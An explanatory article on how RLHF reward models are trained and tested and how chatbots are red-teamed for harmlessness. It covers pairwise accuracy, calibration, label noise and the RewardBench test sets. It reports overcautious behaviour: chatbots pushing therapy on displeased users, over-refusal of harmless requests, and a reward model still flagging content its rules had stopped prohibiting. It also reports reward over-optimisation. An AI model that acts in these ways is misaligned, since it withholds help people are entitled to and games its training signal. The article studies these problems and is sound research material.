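# Evaluating reward models as classifiers and red-teaming chatbots for harmlessness

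## Reward models, harmlessness and the two tests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

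Developers who train a chatbot this way can check their work at two points. They can give the reward model pairs of answers that people have already compared and measure how often it scores the preferred answer higher, which is its pairwise accuracy. They can also try to make the finished chatbot produce something harmful. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) trace RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the current version. The release of ChatGPT then made it famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training.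 Another part rewards the model when a program verifies that its answer is correct, as with a sum or a piece of code. No program can verify in the same way that an answer is kind, tactful or harmless, so developers still rely on scores from learned reward models for those qualities.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline built at the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) typed a message, saw two responses and picked one. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers threw out the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Each remaining choice gives a preference pair, which is one prompt with two responses,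 one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels no longer have to come from people, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists "a carefully prompted LLM" (a large language model) as a usual source alongside human annotators.

The reward model is normally a language model too. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), developers usually start from a copy of the policy and add a small output layer that produces a single number. The model takes the prompt and the response as input, and the number at the last token (a word or piece of a word) is the score.

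To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

```
P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))
                    = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))
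```

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the formula above from an account of how people choose. An annotator perceives each response's value as its score plus random noise, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly this formula. The derivation assumes that all annotators share one underlying score and differ only by noise, so it doesn't separately represent groups of people who want different things.

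Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model predicted badly. For one pair it is

```
loss = -log P(chosen preferred to rejected)
```

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives the first response 2.0 and the second 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^-1), or 73%. If the annotator did choose the first, the loss is -log 0.73, which is 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the model had given that outcome only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores would have cost 0.69 either way. Over many pairs of this kind, a gap of 1.0 gives the lowest average loss when people really do prefer the first response 73% of the time. A wider gap would save a little on the majority and lose more on the rest.

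The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would have given the same 73%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The loss also compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for just one prompt would not change the loss. This will matter when researchers use the scores to compare whole conversations.

### Training the policy and the KL penalty

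In the last step, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). Without a constraint, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores highly but people do not like, because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses and its scores are less reliable for text unlike them. Training a policy towards higher scores until its true quality falls is called over-optimisation.

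The common brake is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

```
total reward = r(response) - β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)
```

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. To estimate the KL term, the training program takes a response the policy has just written and computes the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy. A response that is now ten times as likely as before contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A response that has become less likely contributes a negative amount, but the average over everything the policy writes is never below zero, and it is zero only if the policy has not changed.

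How much the penalty restrains the policy depends on β, and researchers have used very different values. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set it to 0.05 in most of their PPO runs in *RewardBench 2*, so the response in the example would lose about 0.12 points of reward. Bai and colleagues used 0.001. Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the whole penalty under 0.1 points, and they suspected that they could have done without it. These coefficients are only roughly comparable because the reward models may use different scales. Even when the penalty barely restrains the policy, the KL divergence is a useful measure of how far the policy has moved. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so each further gain in reward took a larger departure from the starting policy than the last.

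### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) did this with n = 16 in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and called it rejection sampling. Malik and colleagues use that name for a slightly different method, in which developers collect the highest-scoring responses as data for further training.

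A reward model can be used for reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute once, during training, or for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to every question. The two uses also make different demands on the reward model. Best-of-n sampling returns only responses that the starting policy wrote unaided. Bai and colleagues give the KL divergence for keeping the best k of n samples as log(n/k), which is 2.8 for the best one of 16. Reinforcement learning can take the policy much further than that, into kinds of text that the starting policy would almost never produce. A reward model that picks well among 16 ordinary responses may therefore still fail as a training signal.

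### Helpful, honest and harmless

The mathematics doesn't determine what annotators should prefer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", a phrase that became common. By their definitions, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and is open about its uncertainty. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to aid in a dangerous act, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. They added that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and with who is asking and where. So anyone measuring harmlessness has to state a criterion first, and two studies with different criteria measure slightly different things.

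Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most plainly when a user asks for help with something harmful, because the more useful answer is also the more harmful one. A chatbot that declined every request would be almost perfectly harmless but useless. Bai and colleagues found the same conflict in their reward models. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained reward models on only one kind, and tested them on the other. The models scored far below the roughly 50% expected by chance, so they had learned to prefer responses that were worse by the other measure. Training on a mixture of both kinds largely solved the problem, more easily for large models than for small ones.

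The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness reappeared when the researchers trained policies. At an earlier stage of the project, many of their chatbots recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers' explanation is that a flat "I can't answer that" already earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, so training overshot on harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve. The data made this worse because crowdworkers on the harmlessness task had picked the more harmful response at each turn. This pushed conversations toward more harmful content, and after the first turn the reward model's training data rarely included thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and it is why a harmlessness score should be read alongside a helpfulness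 score.

### Red-teaming, and how the two tests connect

The term red-teaming comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side against a blue team. Computer security later adopted the name for people who attack a system on its owner's behalf. Red-teaming a chatbot means trying to make it behave badly in order to find or measure its failures. Definitions vary. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, describes it as writing prompts that are likely to draw out harmful responses. Ganguli and colleagues include automated attacks as well as human ones, and they count repairing the model afterwards as part of the job.

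In practice, the test of the reward model and the test of the chatbot share data. Bai and colleagues collected their harmlessness comparisons from red-team conversations, in which the attacker saw two responses at every turn and marked the more harmful one. Reversing that label, so that the less harmful response becomes the chosen one, produces an ordinary preference pair. Their first round of collection produced 42,000 such comparisons, against 44,000 for helpfulness. Pairs from attacks on one chatbot help train the reward model for the next, and the researchers test that reward model on pairs they held back.

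Researchers can in turn use the reward model to grade the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues used theirs to score every reply in nearly 39,000 red-team conversations, and took the lowest score in each to measure how badly the chatbot had behaved. This method takes little effort and is consistent, but it has two problems. First, some of the chatbots had been trained, or had their answers selected, to score well on a similar reward model, so they would get good scores more or less by design, as the researchers noted about the RLHF models. Second, the reward model's scores showed RLHF chatbots becoming harder to attack as they grew larger, while the attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size.

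The other objection is that the loss function only compares scores under the same prompt, so the training did not directly teach the reward model to rank different conversations. However, Bai and colleagues ran their reward models on an outside dataset of conversations whose replies were already labelled harmful or not harmful, and the harmful replies scored significantly lower. This suggests that scores are somewhat comparable across conversations, though it does not settle how finely they can be compared.

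Both tests rely on human judgment, and people often disagree. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons that crowdworkers had already labelled, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate the success of attacks carried out by a fourth person. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

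Some of this is honest disagreement about what is harmful, since neither study gave its workers a definition, and some is error. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with unlimited time. Raters who agree can still be wrong if they share a blind spot. Some red-teamers asked for instructions in chemistry or weapon-making, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the raters knew enough to tell whether the instructions would work.

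## What a reward model's accuracy measures

Tests of reward models usually report pairwise accuracy, the percentage of pairs on which the model agrees with the human label. Human raters disagree and make mistakes, so even a flawless reward model might score 75% against ordinary human labels. A score of 75% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was wrong about a quarter of the pairs.

### Only the order of the scores counts

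Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy against a "ground truth reward", an unknown quantity that stands for how good each response really is. Write r for the reward model's score and g for the ground truth. For one prompt and a collection of response pairs,

```
accuracy = share of pairs (A, B) in which
           sign(r(A) - r(B)) = sign(g(A) - g(B))
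```

where the sign is 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The accuracy on a set of prompts is the average over the prompts.

A reward model's accuracy is always relative to a particular set of response pairs, and Razin and colleagues warn that the choice of pairs matters. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only on-policy responses (those the current policy writes) to the training prompts. A test with different prompts and other models' responses can therefore give a misleading estimate.

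Nobody can observe g, so testers put an annotator's label in its place. They count a pair as correct when the chosen response gets the higher score. Here are five invented pairs:

| Pair | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | correct |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | correct |
| 3 | 5.0 | -1.0 | 6.0 | correct |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | wrong (tie) |
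| 5 | -0.5 | 0.4 | -0.9 | wrong |

Three of the five are correct, so the accuracy is 60%. The definition counts a tied score as wrong unless the true rewards also tie, so pair 4 is wrong because its label has a winner. Giving half credit for ties would raise the accuracy to 70%, and dropping tied pairs would raise it to 75%. The treatment of ties can matter in real data too. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts with human ratings on 2,830 pairs. The two agreed on 97.5% of the pairs, or 99.7% excluding ties.

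The size of a gap does not affect accuracy. Pair 3 would count the same if its gap were 0.01 instead of 6.0. Multiplying all ten scores by ten would leave the accuracy at 60% but raise the average Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs from 0.58 to 2.00, mostly because of pair 5. Accuracy therefore does not measure how far apart a reward model scores good and bad responses, and this distance affects how fast a policy learns from the model.

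Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Anthropic's reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data scored well below that on the other kind. Such a result is still informative, because flipping the sign of every score would turn an accuracy of 30% into 70%.

### The ceiling that noisy labels set

Suppose that each label matches the true preference with probability q, and that the reward model ranks a pair correctly with probability a. The reward model matches the label in two cases, when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

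```
measured accuracy = a × q + (1 - a) × (1 - q)
```

With q = 0.75, a perfect reward model has a measured accuracy of 75%. One that is right 90% of the time measures 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, and one that guesses at random measures 50% whatever q is. The noise therefore halves the differences between reward models, so two whose true accuracies differ by ten points appear five points apart. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly four times as many test pairs.

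Testers can't see q directly, but they can ask two people to label the same pairs. Two equally reliable annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

```
agreement = q² + (1 - q)²
q = (1 + √(2 × agreement - 1)) / 2
```

If q is 0.75, each annotator labels three out of four pairs correctly, and two annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs. A perfect reward model would match 75% of one annotator's labels, because only that annotator's errors lower its measured accuracy, whereas both annotators' errors lower their agreement rate. A reward model can therefore match the labels more often than a second annotator would, and this doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

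The calculation assumes that every pair has one true preference, that all annotators are equally reliable on all pairs, and that errors are independent. Real data don't fit any of these assumptions exactly. When pairs vary in difficulty, the formula sets the ceiling too high. If half the pairs are so clear that everyone labels them correctly, and the other half are so close that the labels are random, annotators will agree on 75% of the pairs and the formula will give a ceiling of 85%. But a perfect reward model would match all the clear labels and half the others, or 75% overall.

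Mistakes that annotators share do more damage than individual ones. If annotators all prefer responses with broken web links, a reward model that learns the same preference will match their labels, so its measured accuracy rises while its true accuracy falls.

### Two early measurements

Two projects from 2022 measured this, though their models are now outdated. One was OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so the pairs in the data were far from independent.

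Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models can predict the preferences of labellers whose data they weren't trained on. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. The reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the unseen group with 69.6%. This small drop suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to the labellers. But OpenAI had recruited all the labellers through the same channels and given them the same screening test and instructions, so a reward model that does well on this test could still do badly with people who are less alike.

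The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. By the formula, a single label was right about 84% of the time, and the reward model's measured accuracy of 72.4% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%. The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. The agreement rate is not the upper limit, however, because the same formula allows measured accuracy to rise to about 84%. A separate team, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which could reflect better judgment or only more similar taste.

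The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers is harder to use, because the two groups may not be equally reliable. The crowdworkers were right about 75% of the time if both groups were equally reliable, but only 63% of the time if the researchers were always right. With only about 320 comparisons, the agreement rate also has a sampling error of about five points either way. Bai and colleagues also found that their largest reward model matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because it had learned from many crowdworkers whose individual mistakes partly cancelled out. However, the sample may have been unusual, since the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

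To measure how accuracy depends on size, researchers on the same project trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each roughly four times as large as the last. On held-out pairs of both kinds, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the size was multiplied by a given factor. The same was true of the amount of training data. Because the test labels are noisy, accuracy has to level off at some point, but the steady rise suggests that these reward models had not reached it.

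The trends were somewhat more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness data alone. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first exchange of a conversation and nearly constant afterwards.

Bai and colleagues wanted a standard that did not come from the crowdworkers, so they also evaluated their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to test for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model scored 86%, while another group had reported an average human score of 75%. On three of the pairs, it strongly favoured the worse response. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the model preferred a polished explanation with errors in it to an admission of not knowing. These mistakes may have occurred because people had written the responses, while the training data contained only text from language models.

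### Calibration

Accuracy counts a confident mistake the same as a near miss. Calibration distinguishes them by comparing a model's predicted probabilities with how often its predictions are right. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred, which is 73% for a gap of 1.0. If the labels favour the higher-scoring response in about 73 of 100 pairs with that gap, the reward model is well calibrated at that gap. It would be overconfident if they favoured that response in only 60 pairs, and underconfident if they did so in 90.

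A reliability diagram shows how well a reward model is calibrated. To make one, a tester groups the pairs by predicted probability and plots a point for each group, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the share of correct pairs on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Bai and colleagues used a variant with the score gap on the horizontal axis, where the ideal curve starts at 50% for a gap of zero and climbs towards 100%. They held out 35% of their data, instead of the usual 5%, to have enough pairs at each gap. The reward model trained only on helpfulness data followed the ideal curve very closely. The one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, meaning its rankings were right a little more often than its scores implied.

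A reward model can be accurate but badly calibrated, because accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but turns a predicted probability of 73% into 99.995%. A reward model can also be perfectly calibrated without being much use, for example if it assigns a 60% probability to its preferred response in every pair and is right on 60% of them.

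Label noise also affects calibration, because the test compares predicted probabilities with labels. If labels are right 75% of the time, even a perfect reward model should never assign a probability above 75%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two responses' scores.

Calibration matters because the scores become rewards. If they are calibrated, a developer can convert a rise in reward into a prediction of how often people will prefer the new policy to the old one. Bai and colleagues trusted that conversion only within the range of scores they had tested, and found that calibration got worse at high scores. Accuracy also fell as they raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to exceed. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart and were rarer in the training data. Two high scores also tend to be close together. Training pushes the policy towards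 these high-scoring responses, so average accuracy over all test pairs overstates the reward model's accuracy on the responses that matter most.

A stricter kind of calibration concerns one response at a time. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, call a reward model calibrated if, among all responses that score 0.8, 80% are actually good. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores can't meet this condition as they stand, since only differences between responses to the same prompt have a fixed meaning. The researchers built a reward model, CSRM, that reads a written set of safety rules along with the conversation and returns a score between 0 and 1. They compared it with a general chatbot (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and with classifiers made to flag unsafe text, among them LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. These are their results on CoSApien, a test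 of 200 prompts with unusual safety rules:

| Model | Ranking quality (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.973 | 0.169 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.953 | 0.169 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.925 | 0.156 |
| CSRM | 0.987 | 0.076 |

The area under the precision-recall curve measures ranking and, like pairwise accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores. The calibration error is roughly the average difference between predicted probability and observed frequency. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked responses almost as well as CSRM, but its probabilities were off by about 17 points on average, more than twice CSRM's error. ShieldGemma ranked responses worst of the four models but was better calibrated than two of the others. CSRM's ranking advantage did not hold on another dataset, WildGuardMix, where it ranked worst of all the models for which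 Jiang and colleagues report this measure.

### When people want different answers

The noise calculation treats every disagreement as somebody's error. Suppose instead that 60% of people want a short answer to some question and 40% want a long one. No label is wrong, but the labels will look exactly like noisy labels with q = 0.6, and a reward model that always sides with the majority will score 60% accuracy. Two random people would agree 52% of the time in either case, so agreement rates can't distinguish errors from differences in preference. Critics can then object that "accuracy" is the wrong word because it presumes a single right answer where none exists.

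One way to test the objection is to tell the reward model what the person wanted. Its accuracy should rise sharply if people disagree because they want different things, but only slightly if the disagreements are just mistakes.

Ma and colleagues' benchmark allows that comparison. It contains questions about arts, lifestyle and society from a dataset that records what each asker wanted from the answer. The researchers had Google's Gemini-3-Flash write one response that met those wishes, which became the chosen response, and another that deliberately avoided them. When the reward models had no information about the asker, Gemini-3-Flash itself was the most accurate, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. Given the asker's history and wishes, it reached 98% to 99%. Label noise can't explain the lower accuracy, since the same labels allowed near-perfect accuracy when the model had that information.

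The jump is partly built in, because the responses were written from the same wishes that the model received. The pairs also differ somewhat in ways the design did not intend. Human raters gave the rejected responses good marks for general quality, but still rated them 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful than the chosen ones on a five-point scale. Simple classifiers that looked only at style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common small words, picked the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time. Since guessing gives 50%, style could account for a good part of what the reward models achieved without being given the asker's wishes, though Ma and colleagues take the classifiers' results as evidence that style is not a shortcut.

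Standard reward models became less accurate when the researchers added a user's past questions to the input. Accuracy recovered, and often passed its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts results in use. They took six reward models, used each for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO training with a very small policy, and had a language model grade the answers against each user's wishes. On a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, the benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, while two older personalised test sets scored 0.66 to 0.70. They conclude that accuracy on the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

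That conclusion is stronger than six reward models can support. The ordinary (Spearman) rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The top-weighted measure is high largely because the most accurate reward model also gave the best results. The least accurate model, which averaged 54%, came second in both settings. The PPO runs used no KL penalty, and two of the six policies were worse on average after training than before, so the training results may be erratic.

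For harmlessness, a more direct answer to the objection is to write the criterion down. A response about alcohol might be acceptable from a film studio's chatbot and unacceptable from a children's language tutor. Once the rules are part of the input, each response has a right label again, at least where the rules are clear. To train CSRM this way, Jiang and colleagues took real conversations and had a language model invent rules for each. The response was unsafe under some rules and safe under others, so the same response could appear with opposite labels.

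Their comparisons show how much an accuracy figure depends on the criterion. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that are flagged. LlamaGuard scored 0.95 on WildGuardMix, which uses conventional ideas of harm, but 0.13 on DynaBench, which uses a wide range of other rules written by people. CSRM scored 0.95 and 0.76 on the same two datasets. On CoSApien, CSRM scored 0.95, and no other model in the comparison scored above 0.87.

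Test labels can be wrong even when they are based on written criteria. In two of their pairwise tests, Jiang and colleagues had the reward model score the same response under a strict rule and a lenient one, and counted the model as correct if it rated the response safer under the lenient rule. CSRM was correct on 78% of the first test, against 61% to 65% for three other models. A language model had written the rules, though, and when the researchers checked 100 pairs of rules by hand, they agreed with the intended order for 85%. If 85% of the test labels are right and CSRM's errors are independent of the label errors, 78% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%. But the training pairs came from the same process, so CSRM may have learned the same mistakes. If it matched every wrong label, its true accuracy would be only 63%.

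CSRM also flagged responses that its instructions no longer prohibited. Under the full set of rules, it flagged 84% of responses that broke one particular rule. When the researchers deleted that rule, it still flagged about 72% of them, even though they now counted as safe by the standard used to label its training data. The rate fell to about 14% only when the researchers replaced the rule with explicit permission. A developer who deletes a rule and expects the reward model to stop applying it would be wrong about most of these responses, and a test that never changes the rules would not reveal the problem.

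## How reward model test sets are built

The easiest way to get a test set for a reward model is to hold back part of its training data. That part shares its annotators, prompts and source models with the rest, so the test misses mistakes the annotators have in common, and their disagreements limit how high a model can score. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the maximum score at 60% to 70% for two widely used sets, Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Developers also hold back different data, so readers can't use the scores to rank one developer's reward model against another's.

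A purpose-built test set consists of pairs of responses in which one is worse for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a false statement. A good reward model should score the better response higher in every pair. The builders can also include kinds of prompts that are rare in training data and report a separate score for each kind.

### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built the first widely used set of this kind. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response:

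| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often a fluent answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution |

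The code pairs are the easiest to verify. Each consists of a working program and a version with a bug, and the two are almost the same length, so a reward model can't choose between them by appearance. The mathematics pairs compare human reference answers with a language model's wrong ones, so a reward model could get some of them right just by telling human writing from machine writing. In the easiest chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, wrote the rejected ones. The chosen responses are about three and a half times as long on average, so a preference for long answers would be enough to do well.

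Lambert and colleagues also wanted to test chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such a chatbot has no output for a score, but the mathematics of DPO implies one:

```
r(response) = β × log(P_trained(response) / P_start(response)) + β × log Z
```

P_trained and P_start are the probabilities of the response under the trained policy and the starting policy. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt. The pair counts as correct if

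```
log(P_trained(chosen) / P_start(chosen))
    > log(P_trained(rejected) / P_start(rejected))
```

Suppose training made the chosen response three times as likely and the rejected one twice as likely. The log-ratios are 1.10 and 0.69, so the model is scored as correct on the pair, even if it would still write the rejected response more often. The tester needs both the trained policy and the starting policy, which some developers don't publish. DPO models did reasonably well on the new pairs but badly on older sets of human preferences. Tulu 2 70B, for example, scored 76.1 overall but 52.8% on the older sets, where the leading models trained as reward models scored 71% to 75%.

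Scores on RewardBench rose quickly. Starling-RM-34B led at launch, according to Ai2's announcement, *RewardBench*, but it is already fifth in Lambert and colleagues' table, with 81.4 to the leader's 89.0. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports scores between 90.2 and 95.0 for six reward models, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry, *RewardBench*, now lists the test set as saturated. When the leading models get only one pair in twenty wrong, a few incorrect labels can change their order.

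### RewardBench 2

In June 2025, Malik and colleagues at Ai2 released RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them from previously unpublished, real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common chatbot tests. Most earlier sets had reused prompts from such tests, which chatbot developers may have trained their models on.

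| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program |
| Math | 183 | The answer is wrong | Majority vote among models' answers, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that they should decline | GPT-4o with written criteria, then by hand |
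| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | By hand, for the method but not for every item |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | By hand |

In the factuality domain, some false statements are mistakes that models made unprompted, and others are errors that the researchers told a model to insert. Reward models were worse at spotting the unprompted mistakes. Slightly over half of the items contain inserted errors, so the factuality score probably overstates how well a reward model will handle unprompted ones. The researchers also discarded the roughly 30% of candidate items on which the two language models disagreed. This removes doubtful labels but probably also many of the hardest cases.

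For precise instruction following, the same model wrote all four responses to a given prompt. If different models had written them, a weak model's response might have followed the instruction while a strong model's otherwise better response broke it, and it would have been unclear which should score higher.

The researchers also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built from. A test set whose correct responses all came from Llama would therefore give Llama-based reward models an advantage. The responses in RewardBench 2 come from twenty models, which should reduce this advantage.

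### One correct response in four

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets the point only if the correct one scores highest. Random guessing therefore averages 25%, instead of the 50% expected with two responses, which leaves a wider gap between random and good scorers. The format also resembles best-of-n sampling, in which a single bad response is selected if it scores highest.

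Suppose that a reward model ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would win all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. They are not independent, because the same correct response appears in all three, and a reward model that underrates it will tend to lose several at once. A random scorer, for example, ranks the correct response first 25% of the time, but would win three independent comparisons only 12.5% of the time.

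With 90% accuracy per comparison, the score can lie anywhere between 70% and 90%. It is 70% if no two errors fall on the same prompt, and 90% if every prompt with an error has three. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and they call the new set much harder. But the change of format alone could lower the score of a reward model with 90% accuracy by up to 20 points, so the drop is weak evidence of how much harder the individual comparisons are.

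### Questions with several right answers

Pairwise accuracy doesn't apply to two equally good responses, since neither should score higher. The Ties domain contains questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model's result is a weighted combination of two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

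A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.5 and the wrong answer brown 1.0 meets both conditions, because the gap between blue and brown is 1.5 and the gap between red and blue is only 0.5. If red scored 6.0 instead, the order would still be right, but the gap between red and blue would be 3.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this implies that 97% of people would prefer red to blue. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer red every time. This is harmless for a question about rainbows, but similar scoring on other questions could make a chatbot repetitive or opinionated.

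### Which response counts as safe

The safety scores depend on who decided which requests a chatbot should refuse. In RewardBench, the labels come largely from the makers of earlier datasets. A refusal is the correct response for 490 of the 740 safety prompts. These 490 include requests for dangerous or offensive content from an Ai2 collection, 136 questions from a dataset called Do-Not-Answer, and 154 harmful prompts from XSTest, a set designed to measure over-refusal. The other 250 prompts, also from XSTest, are harmless but contain a trigger word that makes them look harmful, and the correct response is to answer them. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 66% on this section, and one that always preferred answers would score 34%, so the section penalises excessive caution less than excessive compliance.

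For the safety part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues started from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out, and adapted its categories and its written criteria for judging responses. They left out some categories on which opinion is divided or still changing, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the chatbot as a person. The criteria sometimes allow a partial refusal. They used GPT-4o to judge which responses complied, then checked every example by hand.

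Each item has one response that correctly declines and three that comply. A reward model that always ranked refusals highest would score close to 100%, compared with 66% on the older section, so the older section is the better test for over-refusal. Malik and colleagues describe the domain as a test of both complying and refusing correctly, but it can't detect a reward model that rewards over-refusal because declining is always correct.

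In borderline cases, the score depends on the judgment of whoever chose the correct response. In one published example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The response labeled correct refuses and warns of infection and scarring, while the rejected ones give instructions. A tattoo artist, or a developer who wants to prevent injuries among people who will go ahead anyway, might prefer instructions with hygiene advice. A reward model that scored instructions above the refusal for that reason would be marked wrong.

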